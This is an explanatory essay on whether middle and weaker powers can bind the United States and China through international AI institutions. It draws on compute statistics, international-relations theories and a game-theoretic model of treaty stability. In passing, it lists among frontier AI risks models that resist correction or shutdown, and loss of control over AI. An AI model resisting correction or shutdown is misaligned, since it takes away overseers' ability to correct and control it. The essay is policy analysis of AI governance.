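# Whether weaker states can bind stronger states through international AI institutions

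## Who controls frontier AI, and what it means to bind a state

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer questions, help with research and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies train them, nearly all in the United States or China, but the risks reach every country, whether or not its government had any say in the training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists risks that include help towards chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

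The United States and China are the leading states in this field because they host the frontier developers. Every other state counts as a weaker state in this one respect, including wealthy ones such as Germany and Japan. Some weaker states, the middle powers, still have influence over AI through a market, an industry or a diplomatic position. Weaker states can try to limit the leading states and their companies through treaties, international bodies, control of supplies and rules for their own markets. Their chances of success depend first on who controls the means of making frontier models.

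### Training runs and compute thresholds

A company makes a model through a training run, which applies a learning procedure to a very large body of data on thousands of chips at once. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two decimal numbers is one FLOP. "Compute" means the chips and processing power used.

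Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that rate, the training run took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, which had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

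A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law of 2025 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Thresholds appeal to legislators because a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, long before anyone knows what the model can do. But a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold that only the largest run reaches today will in a year cover models trained with a fifth of the leading model's compute. Epoch AI's statistics instead define a frontier model as one that ranks among the five largest by training compute when it is released. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models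 or how long they trained them, so outside analysts have to estimate much of the training compute from chips, time and test results.

### Where the chips, the models and the money are

The newest count of compute by country uses customs records and figures for domestic chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives a higher and widely circulated figure, with the United States and China hosting around 90% of supercomputing capacity. That matches an older Epoch AI estimate from May 2025, which gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15%.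 Because the older estimate covers clusters and the newer one tracks chips across borders, the gap between 90% and 82% doesn't prove that compute has spread.

China's share is the least certain of these figures because its companies also use smuggled chips and rent capacity abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (the usual yardstick), with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million worldwide. China may therefore have access to between about a tenth and a quarter of the total. Companies' disclosed plans would raise the American share of AI data centres' power capacity from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026).

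China's position looks different in counts of models. Stanford HAI credits American organisations with 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones with 30 and South Korean ones with five. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models in a larger sample of 164 from the same year. Which country leads depends on which models are included, but no third country comes close in either count. Akimitsu also measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which can be converted into an equivalent number of equal-sized competitors. By developer, the 2025 models are as dispersed as if about twenty equal-sized firms had made them, but by country the equivalent is about two and a half equal-sized states. The two leaders are close in quality, with the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026,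 according to Stanford HAI (2026).

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites private AI investment in 2025 of about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, a large part of it on AI. The EU's July 2026 tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money.

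A weaker state therefore faces two leading countries in different positions. China's models are nearly as good as those of the United States, despite a fraction of the chips and reported investment, and a limit on compute would affect the two countries differently.

### The developers and their home states

Five American developers have the most compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been first. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers,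 advertising and recommendation systems, scientific models and other uses. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai.

The company that uses AI chips may not own them, and the chips may be in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, and American companies often build data centres abroad. A country can therefore host a data centre full of advanced chips that a company in California uses. It could inspect the building or cut the power, but the company could move the work to another site.

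Setting limits on the company itself is harder. Governments enforce their laws on their own territory. American officials can license a developer, search its offices, fine it and prosecute its managers, but Brazilian officials can do none of this in San Francisco unless the US government lets them. Schwab and colleagues write that weaker states have to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. A treaty does not solve this problem, because treaties place duties on states, which then have to impose them on firms. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The US government would therefore have to agree to any international limit on what OpenAI may train, and then enforce it.

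A home state has a strong hold over its AI developers. In June 2026, a single US order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, which no other government could have done with one order. According to Brookings, the export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both until the government lifted the controls.

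According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht concludes that international instruments cannot bind a United States that treats control of its own AI development as a strategic imperative, and that weaker states should concentrate on how people use models within their borders. This judgement depends on current American politics, which can change. It also doesn't rule out influencing a foreign firm without its home state's consent. A government can attach conditions to sales in its own market or withhold something the firm needs, though few weaker states are in a position to do either.

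### Three groups of weaker states

A state counts as weaker here if it hosts no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues put a jurisdiction in that category if no company headquartered there had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models below that threshold. The United Kingdom also counts as weaker because Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, belongs to the American group Alphabet.

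Some weaker states supply chips or the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. By Akimitsu's figures, Taiwan produces 92% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into an AI chip. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and Japan provides wafers, materials and equipment. These are chokepoints, stages of a supply chain with few suppliers, whom buyers cannot quickly replace. States with a large market share are not necessarily free to use it as leverage, because American export rules apply to some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

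Other states have large markets. The clearest case is the EU, which is not a state but makes market law for 27 of them. India and Brazil also have many users. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave, and that public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. AI is only a small part of that spending. A threat to close a market is also weaker when the government's own companies and hospitals want the product.

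Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models, and only 24 have compute suited to training advanced ones, according to Oxford research reported in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. About 160 members of the United Nations therefore have no such data centres. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats researchers' terms for this divide: a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert". A state in the desert has its vote in international bodies, its diplomacy, and the right to pass laws at home. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions, but a frontier developer would lose little by leaving either market.

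The groups overlap. The Netherlands supplies chipmaking machines and is part of the EU market, and South Korea sells memory chips and develops its own AI models.

### What counts as binding

Lawyers call a treaty binding once it is in force for a state. A stricter definition is more useful for questions of power. Under it, a rule binds a state or firm when the rule makes them act differently than they otherwise would have.

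A state can consult others on a treaty, sign it and comply with it without being bound by it. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A leading state invites forty smaller states to comment on the draft, then signs, and for two years no company on its territory exceeds the limit. If its companies had never planned a run above 8 × 10²⁶, because a run at the limit would tie up at least 200,000 chips they needed for paying customers, the treaty has bound nobody. If a company had scheduled a run of 3 × 10²⁷ and the government had stopped it only because of the treaty, the treaty would have bound them both. The case is less clear if the company cuts the run to 1.5 × 10²⁷ and goes ahead, because the state is in breach even though the treaty has halved the size of the run.

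This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Analysts have to infer it from chip orders, budgets, earlier plans and the conduct of firms outside the treaty. A record of compliance proves little about whether the treaty changed a state's behavior, since states tend to join treaties they would obey anyway. It also matters who caused the change. If the United States and China agreed on a cap and 150 other governments then signed it, the cap might bind both leading states without the 150 having bound anyone.

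### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to an organisation that performs badly. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). Voice carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave, but where leaving is easy, the people who would have complained most effectively leave first. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly despite competition from lorries because its most demanding customers had switched to them and public money covered the lost revenue.

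Among states, voice means arguing, voting or blocking inside an institution. Exit means leaving an institution or a relationship, or credibly threatening to, and many treaties contain a clause that allows withdrawal. The railway example suggests that weaker states may gain little leverage from exit, because it puts pressure on a supplier only when losing the customer would hurt the supplier.

A country whose banks, ministries and hospitals run on American models would have to give up those services to exit. The disruption at home would be immediate, while the supplier would lose a small part of its revenue. In work from 1945 that Akimitsu cites, Hirschman described how, when one trading partner depends on the other much more than the reverse, the less dependent one can turn the trade into political power. Leaving has become easier in one respect. Chinese developers release models close to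 the frontier that anyone can download and run at very low cost, and nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry already holds. But the next version will again come from a leading state, and the ministry still needs chips to run it. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites a Center for European Policy Analysis estimate that independence from both leading states in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years.

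A state that produces AI services risks much less by leaving an institution than a state that depends on them. If the United States leaves an AI treaty, it keeps its developers, data centres and models. It loses its seat and some goodwill, and faces whatever penalties the remaining members can impose. It can also withhold services that others depend on. The June 2026 directive had this effect for days or weeks, although withholding services from most users was not its stated aim.

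If the leading state leaves, how much the remaining members can hurt it depends on whether they supply chipmaking equipment, have a large market, or have neither. If the Netherlands refused to sell it ASML's machines, the harm would come slowly, because chips already in service would keep working. If Europe refused to admit a model, the developer would lose sales and European users would lose a tool. A state with neither chips nor a large market has almost nothing to withhold, so it has to rely on voice, meaning what it can achieve by arguing and voting within an institution. That works only if small states' votes count there and the leading state has some reason to stay.

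## Realist and institutionalist accounts of why strong states accept limits

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether a powerful state ever has good reason to stay in an institution that limits it. Realists see world politics as a contest for power and security, in which institutions reflect the distribution of power. Institutionalists accept much of this but argue that rules can still change what self-interested states do. The two schools' best-known exchange, in the journal *International Security* in 1994 and 1995, left open how institutions work when one member is far stronger than the rest. Five other accounts address that case more directly.

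### Mearsheimer and the distribution of power

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions about states:

1. They have no government above them.
2. Each has some military means of hurting the others.
3. None can be certain what the others intend.
4. Their most basic aim is to survive.
5. They think strategically about survival, although they sometimes miscalculate.

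Mearsheimer argues that realism's assumptions, none of which makes states aggressive on its own, together lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can relative to their rivals. A state considering an agreement therefore worries that its partner will cheat. It also worries about relative gains, and may turn down a beneficial agreement because a rival would gain more. In his account, the most powerful states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. He concludes that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have very little effect of their own. He describes NATO as an American tool for dealing with the Soviet Union, and argues that the balance between the two superpowers, not NATO itself, kept the peace in Europe.

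Rivals can still make deals if the terms roughly match their relative power and ease their fears of cheating, as the superpowers did with Cold War arms control. By this reasoning, it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept a cap on AI training runs. The United States has far more AI compute than China, and a cap low enough for both countries to reach would remove part of that advantage. American officials might refuse it even if they believed it would make the United States safer.

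States also worry about cheating. Mearsheimer stresses that a breach in military matters can bring defeat before the victim has time to respond. A secret training run might do the same if the resulting model gave a quick military advantage, though nobody knows how quick it would be. The wishes of weaker states hardly affect this calculation. For example, a treaty's benefits to Kenya would not threaten the United States, but they would not give it a reason to sign.

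### Keohane and Martin's reply

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, agree with realists that states are self-interested and that no higher authority enforces their agreements. They expect states to cooperate only where they can gain jointly. In those cases, an institution can inform members about what the others are doing, make bargaining easier and make promises more credible. It can also help when several agreements would suit everyone but each state prefers a different one. A rule that singles out one agreement gives states a focal point, an option they can converge on. A compute threshold could serve as a focal point.

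Much of the reply concerns realism's record. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might fall apart and the European Community weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, but five years later both were expanding. Keohane and Martin also ask why governments would spend so much on institutions if they made no difference. In another reply to Mearsheimer, Ruggie points out that American policymakers after 1945 had institutional aims, including the United Nations and European unification, and that realists opposed them at every turn.

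Keohane and Martin cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who showed that relative gains are unlikely to have much effect if the joint gains are large or if more than two states take part. Frontier AI is close to the two-state exception because, although many states would sign a treaty, the two leading states would mainly watch each other.

Keohane and Martin's best evidence that rules matter comes from oil pollution at sea. Ronald Mitchell found that compliance depended on the kind of rule, and that new requirements for ships' tanks greatly reduced deliberate discharges of oil. Inspectors can check a tank in port, but a discharge at night in mid-ocean usually has no witness. Keohane and Martin also cite the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain wanted its European partners to keep up sanctions against Argentina. Martin found that the European Community made this easier because members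 could link sanctions to their dispute over budget contributions. Mearsheimer replied that the deal was not difficult to strike, and Keohane and Martin in turn pointed to public protests and challenges to governments in some of the countries involved.

Neither case involves weak states restraining a strong one on a matter of survival. Keohane and Martin themselves expect the distribution of capabilities to shape institutions, and they concede that researchers can almost never observe an institution changing while all else stays the same. Their account implies a real but limited role for an international AI agency, which could tell each leading state how much compute the other was using and so remove one reason to race. Weaker states would benefit too, if the leaders wanted the information enough to let the agency collect it.

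### Grieco on the demand for voice

Joseph Grieco, a realist whose work on relative gains Mearsheimer relies on, tried to explain why European integration sped up just when many realists expected it to stall. The Maastricht Treaty, in force from November 1993, gave the European Community's institutions more power and set a timetable for a single currency. In *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme* (1995), Grieco drew on Hirschman's idea of voice. He argued that weaker partners risk being dominated by a stronger one, so if they share an interest in cooperating, they will look for rules that give them an effective say over what it does. They may therefore want more formal ties to a powerful neighbour rather than keep their distance.

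Grieco notes that the idea has a long history among realists. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the school, described the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s as a French attempt to limit German power. *State interests and institutional rule trajectories* (Grieco 1996), a longer article, develops the neorealist reading of Maastricht further.

For AI, this thesis suggests that middle powers that depend on American models will ask for seats on whatever bodies decide on access, testing and release. A seat that carries only a right to comment on decisions others have already made would not meet the thesis's standard of effective voice. But the thesis explains only why weaker states want such rules. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007) objects in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace* that it gives no convincing reason for the stronger partner to agree.

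### Ikenberry on restraint that pays

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) explains why a state that has just won a major war might accept limits on its new power. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or use its temporary advantage to build an order that they accept. Building such an order saves it from having to force its way in every dispute, and the order may outlast its lead. The others will accept the order only if they no longer fear domination or abandonment, so the leading state has to offer them some protection against both. It does this through what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, joining institutions that limit how it can use its power. In return, the others commit themselves to rules that it likes.

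Ikenberry compares the resulting order to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do. The losers can accept defeat because they do not lose everything. States can go further toward such an order when the gap in power between them is larger and when they are democracies. A larger gap makes the bargain more attractive to both sides, because the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and the others have more to fear. Democracies can make more credible commitments than other states.

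The main case is the United States between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In Ikenberry's account, the United States tried to bind other countries to these institutions while keeping as much freedom as possible for itself, but the institutions inevitably set some limits on it too. Ikenberry had used the same reasoning in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) to explain why America's alliances outlived the Soviet Union.

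Critics doubt that the limits were real. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but is sceptical that interlocking institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. Glaser (2019) argues that a powerful state cannot effectively constrain its own use of force when the stakes are high enough, and he counts self-binding among the theoretical weaknesses of the idea of a liberal international order. The disagreement is hard to settle from the post-war record because the United States wanted roughly what its institutions required for much of that time, so its compliance is weak evidence that they bound it. Ikenberry (2019) later reconsidered the argument in light of the Iraq War and what he calls the Trump administration's radical assault on the post-war order.

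A leading AI state that followed this logic would promise its allies dependable access to its models and a share in overseeing them. In exchange, the allies would adopt its safety standards and build on its technology instead of China's. As a democracy, the United States should find this promise easier to make than China would. The promise would probably have to cover orders like the one in June 2026 that took two of Anthropic's models offline. Allied governments had no vote on that order, even though their hospitals or ministries could have been relying on the models.

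### Eilstrup-Sangiovanni on binding a rising state early

Ikenberry writes about a leading state that is already dominant. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers a state that is still rising, whose neighbours expect it to become stronger. The neighbours want it to promise not to exploit its future strength, and it wants to make that promise because they may otherwise attack while they still can. But both sides know in advance that once it is strong, it will have no reason to keep the promise.

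She shows this with a model of two states bargaining over territory. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the whole territory is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If they fight now, the rising state wins with a probability of 0.4. The declining state can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it will accept a settlement that leaves it half the territory. The rising state also prefers this settlement, since it can expect only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war. Some years later, the rising state's chance of winning is 0.7. War is now worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the declining state, so the rising state can demand 0.8 of the territory and get it. A declining state that foresees this will fight at the start, even though a lasting equal division would give it as much as it can expect from war and would leave the rising state better off.

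An institution can prevent the war if it guarantees that division. Members set their votes to match their strength when they join, and require unanimity for any later change that affects voting power. The institution must also keep the rising state from leaving. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks reputation and ordinary sanctions are too weak when survival is at stake. She proposes stronger measures, such as shifting resources between members, merging their armies or arms industries, and creating investments or a common currency that a departing state would lose. Economic gains that depend on the institution help only once some of these measures are in place. States are more likely to choose this over preventive war if war would be very damaging, if outside allies are unreliable, or if they face a common outside threat.

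Her main case is West Germany after 1945. The Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, gave Germany the same number of votes as France and Italy, and a joint authority could veto mergers and new investment in German heavy industry. Britain proposed a looser scheme that would also have freed trade in coal and steel, but without the power to supervise and limit production. France rejected it, which suggests that cheaper steel was not the main purpose. Germany agreed because it was divided and occupied, and membership offered a way to shed Allied limits on its steel output and regain its standing as an equal.

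Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's other case ended badly for the weaker states. In 1834 Prussia and seventeen other German states formed a customs union, the Zollverein. Prussians made up 15 million of its 23.5 million people, yet each state had one vote and decisions required unanimity. The union tied Prussia's economy to its neighbours but left its army largely unconstrained. In June 1866 most members of the German Confederation, a looser military league, voted to mobilise against Prussia. Prussia left the Confederation that day and two days later invaded Saxony, Hanover and Hesse-Cassel, all of which had shared in decades of growing trade and customs revenue. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni calls the Zollverein a halfway mechanism. She acknowledges that she picked two cases in which integration happened, so they cannot show how often rising states refuse to integrate.

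The model implies that weaker states facing a rising AI power should seek limits early, since the terms get worse each year that the lead grows. Even now, the terms may be poor. The declining state in the model got half the territory because it could fight for it, but no weaker state can credibly threaten the United States with war over AI. Its bargaining power has to come from something else, such as the supply of chipmaking machines. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also notes that the American presence in Europe made it less risky for Germany's neighbours to bind themselves to Germany. States trying to bind the United States would have no comparable guarantor.

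### Gruber on joining at a loss

The accounts so far treat membership as a sign that a state expects to benefit. Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, disputes the common view that institutions form only if they leave all their members better off. A group of states may be able to set up an institution on its own and gain from it regardless of who else joins, which Gruber calls go-it-alone power. Once the group acts, the other states can no longer keep the old arrangement. They can join or stay outside, and either choice may leave them worse off than before.

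Suppose a country earns 5 from trade. Its two largest partners form a bloc that diverts business away from outsiders, and the country's income falls to 2. Inside the bloc it would earn 3, so it joins freely and stays, although it earns 2 less than before the bloc existed. Its decision depends on its outside option, meaning what it would get by staying out, and the founders have made that worse. Threatening to leave achieves little, because many of the founders would still benefit without it. Gruber's main examples are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when doing so contradicts balance-of-power thinking, but rejects his explanation for why institutions have multiplied.

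If the United States and a few partners reserved the best chips and models for states that adopted their rules, many governments would sign an American-led AI agreement. On Gruber's argument, their signatures would show only that they preferred joining to being excluded. Weaker states can in principle use go-it-alone power against a leading state too, if they can form an agreement that benefits them without its participation and makes staying outside uncomfortable for it.

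### Stone on fair rules and informal control

Some institutions give small states more formal power than realists would expect. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains this as a bargain between a leading state and weaker ones. The leading state has good alternatives to any institution, so it will take part only if it can protect its most important interests there. Weaker states will take part only if the institution is not simply the leader's instrument. The formal rules therefore give weaker states more control over ordinary business than their power would suggest, while informal practices let the leader take over when something vital is at stake. The leader has to do so sparingly, because if it constantly overrode the rules, the other states would stop treating the institution as legitimate and the leader would lose the benefits it provides.

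Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. The United States holds only about a sixth of the votes, but Stone found that borrowers important to American foreign policy tended to get easier conditions and softer enforcement. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes a similar bargain, in which powerful states write legal safeguards into an organisation's founding contract to win the support of weaker states, which have less access to its staff and are less able to assemble majorities.

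An AI agency with equal votes could work in the same way. It would need confidential information about training runs and engineers who understand frontier models, and most of both would come from a handful of American and Chinese companies. A leading state could delay an inspection or narrow its scope without casting a vote. If Stone is right, weaker states should care about who staffs the agency and who supplies its data at least as much as about its voting rules. They should also expect the agency's limits to bind a leading state on minor matters but not on those it considers vital, which may well include frontier training.

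### Monetary union as a test

European monetary union is a useful test because Germany, by far the strongest monetary power in Europe, gave up its own currency. From 1979 the European Monetary System kept members' exchange rates within agreed bands. In practice the Bundesbank, the German central bank, set interest rates to suit Germany, and the other members had to follow or devalue. Grieco cites economists who thought the German authorities' aversion to inflation and external deficits may have been the ultimate outside limit on Europe's ability to reduce unemployment in the 1980s. France could complain, but it had no vote on the Bundesbank's decisions.

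Under the Maastricht Treaty, the new European Central Bank (ECB) was to set one interest rate for the whole area. The governor of each national central bank in the union received a single vote on its council, whatever the size of the country's economy. This gave France a vote on the rate, though not control over it, and Germany lost the control it had held.

Germany kept most of its monetary philosophy. The treaty made stable prices the ECB's primary aim, as they were the Bundesbank's, and the ECB's statute forbids governments from instructing it. Countries had to meet limits on inflation, deficits and debt before they could join, and the bank has its seat in Frankfurt. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, Grieco offered two explanations for Germany's consent. German officials may have believed they could still defend their main objectives, especially price stability, or they may have accepted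 less influence in exchange for a stronger European coalition against Japan. She replies that if the first is true, monetary union hardly constrained Germany, and if the second is true, the motive was rivalry with Japan and had little to do with restraining German power.

Later events suggest that the first part of her reply goes too far. In September 2012 the ECB announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of governments in financial trouble. Jens Weidmann, the president of the Bundesbank, cast the only vote against, and the decision stood. If the Bundesbank had still controlled its own currency, it would not have made that promise, so the rule bound it by the stricter definition. But the German government did not fight the decision, and Germany kept more control where its taxpayers' money was directly at risk. When euro countries set up their permanent rescue fund in 2012 under a separate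 treaty, Germany received enough votes to block major decisions. Donnelly (2019), in *Power Politics, Voting Rules, and the non-EU components of Europe’s financial stability*, looks to great powers to explain why such institutions exist outside the EU.

No single account explains all of this. Grieco's thesis fits what France asked for, and Stone's distinction between ordinary and vital matters roughly fits what Germany gave up and what it kept. Ikenberry can explain why Germany accepted this, since it gained a large and stable home market and the trust of its neighbours. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's argument about timing fits the 1950s better than Maastricht, by which time Germany was rich and sovereign. German reunification in 1990 revived old fears and gave Germany a reason to reassure others, but European governments had commissioned the plan for monetary union in June 1988, seventeen months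 before the Berlin Wall fell. Gruber's argument applies mainly to countries that had to choose between joining and letting France and Germany go ahead without them.

Germany's case is a poor guide to how a state that expects a decisive lead in AI would behave. Germany sold much of what it made to its partners and needed them to keep buying. It could expect to remain Europe's largest economy, but not to become strong enough to ignore its neighbours. Monetary union is also hard to leave, because a country that does so must introduce a new currency and risks a run on its banks. Leaving an ordinary AI treaty would carry no comparable penalty. Prussia may be the closer parallel. It accepted equal votes while Austria could still check it militarily, and it used force once it was strong enough to win.

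### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ most clearly over the effect of a large gap in power. Ikenberry argues that it makes a bargain easier, because the leader can bear the losses that come with restraint and the others badly want that restraint. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's reasoning implies the opposite, because the weaker side can extract less as the gap grows. How much the leader needs the others partly reconciles the two views. The United States in 1945 was dominant but wanted allies against the Soviet Union, bases near Soviet borders and markets for American goods. Today American AI developers need Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers, foreign customers and sites for data centres. A leader that needed none of these would gain little from other countries' consent, even if it could get that consent with few concessions.

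Expectations about the future matter as much. A state has reason to write rules now that will protect it later if it thinks its lead will fade, but not if it thinks its lead will become permanent. Some people in government may come to believe that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, would make their state's lead permanent. Restraint would then look pointless to them, even if they were wrong. But the best Chinese models are so close behind the best American ones that neither leading state can be sure of winning. Each might therefore prefer limits on the eventual winner to the risk of being the loser, which is the constitutional bargain that Ikenberry describes. Weaker states would have their best chance to shape such limits before the result is clear.

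The remaining disagreement is over whether the leader can get what it wants alone. If the United States mainly fears that China will overtake it, it can respond by building faster, without an agreement. If it fears that any developer, including a Chinese one, might lose control of a very capable model, its own restraint is not enough and it needs an agreement that others will keep. The institutions Keohane and Martin describe are useful in this second case, and a payoff model can show how large the danger must be before joining is better than staying out. Weaker states also face the question of whether they can get what they want without the leader. According to a Carnegie Endowment study of global governance, any restored or new order will have to come from middle-power cooperation, regional institutions or networks of officials, companies and civil society groups. By Gruber's reasoning,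 such a group could put pressure on an absent leader only if its members gained from their agreement without the leader, and if the leader lost something it valued by staying out.

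## When the leading AI state gains from joining a treaty

A leading state has a reason to join a treaty that limits its AI development if it expects to do better inside the treaty than outside it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model this comparison mathematically in the second appendix of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Most of the paper is about chips that could prove to foreign inspectors how their owners use them, but the model applies to any agreement that two rivals could break in secret.

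### Keeping a treaty or breaking it

Two states, or two blocs, have an agreement on AI. Each can keep it or secretly break it to get ahead. When the other side discovers the breach, it drops the agreement as well, and the two race without limits. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of a treaty that both sides keep. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1 and measure everything else against it.
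- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war, catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it. A catastrophe is worth 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that defects first goes on to win, provided no catastrophe happens.

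Defeat is also worth 0. A state that breaks the treaty therefore gains only if the race ends without a catastrophe and it comes out ahead, so its expected payoff is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Keeping the treaty pays 1. The treaty is stable when neither state can do better by breaking it, that is, when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Dividing both sides by the first two terms gives the chance of winning above which cheating is worthwhile, 1 / (U(W) × (1 − P(doom))). With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, this is 1 / 1.35, or 0.74, so a state would have to believe that cheating gave it about a 74% chance of winning. If inspectors discover breaches quickly, the other side can respond before the cheating state builds much of a lead, and P(W|D) stays near one half. The expected value of cheating is then only 0.675.

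Both input values are judgements. Aarne and Petrie reason that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if governments valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 if they mainly wanted to keep what they have. Their estimate of P(doom) starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They settle on 10% because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind, and because the survey probably missed lesser catastrophes such as a war over AI.

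The result depends heavily on the prize. If U(W) is 2 and P(doom) stays at 0.1, cheating pays from a 56% chance of winning, only slightly better than even. A P(doom) of one third brings the threshold back to 75%. Above a certain level of danger, even a state certain to win would keep the treaty. Setting P(W|D) to 1 shows that this happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third for a prize of 1.5. (The appendix prints this threshold as 1/U(W), but that is a slip, as its own inequality shows.)

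### A leader, a follower and everyone else

In the analysis so far, both states have had the same prospects. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join a treaty, given plausible values for the prize and the danger, but they do not work through an example. The calculations below extend their formula to unequal states and do not appear in their paper.

With the values from the paper's example, the leader would stay out of the treaty because it expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing and 1 from the treaty. The follower expects only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from racing, so it would sign. The leader would join if it came to believe that P(doom) is above about 0.17, since its expected payoff from racing, 1.5 × 0.8 × (1 − P(doom)), would then fall below 1. It would also join if concessions raised its payoff from the treaty above 1.08, or if other states cut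 its chance of winning from 80% to 70%, which would lower its expected payoff from racing to 0.945.

The table gives the P(doom) above which a leader prefers an equal treaty, for different prizes and chances of winning.

| Leader's chance of winning | U(W) = 1.5 | U(W) = 2 | U(W) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 70% | 5% | 29% | 52% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 58% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% | 63% |
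| 100% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

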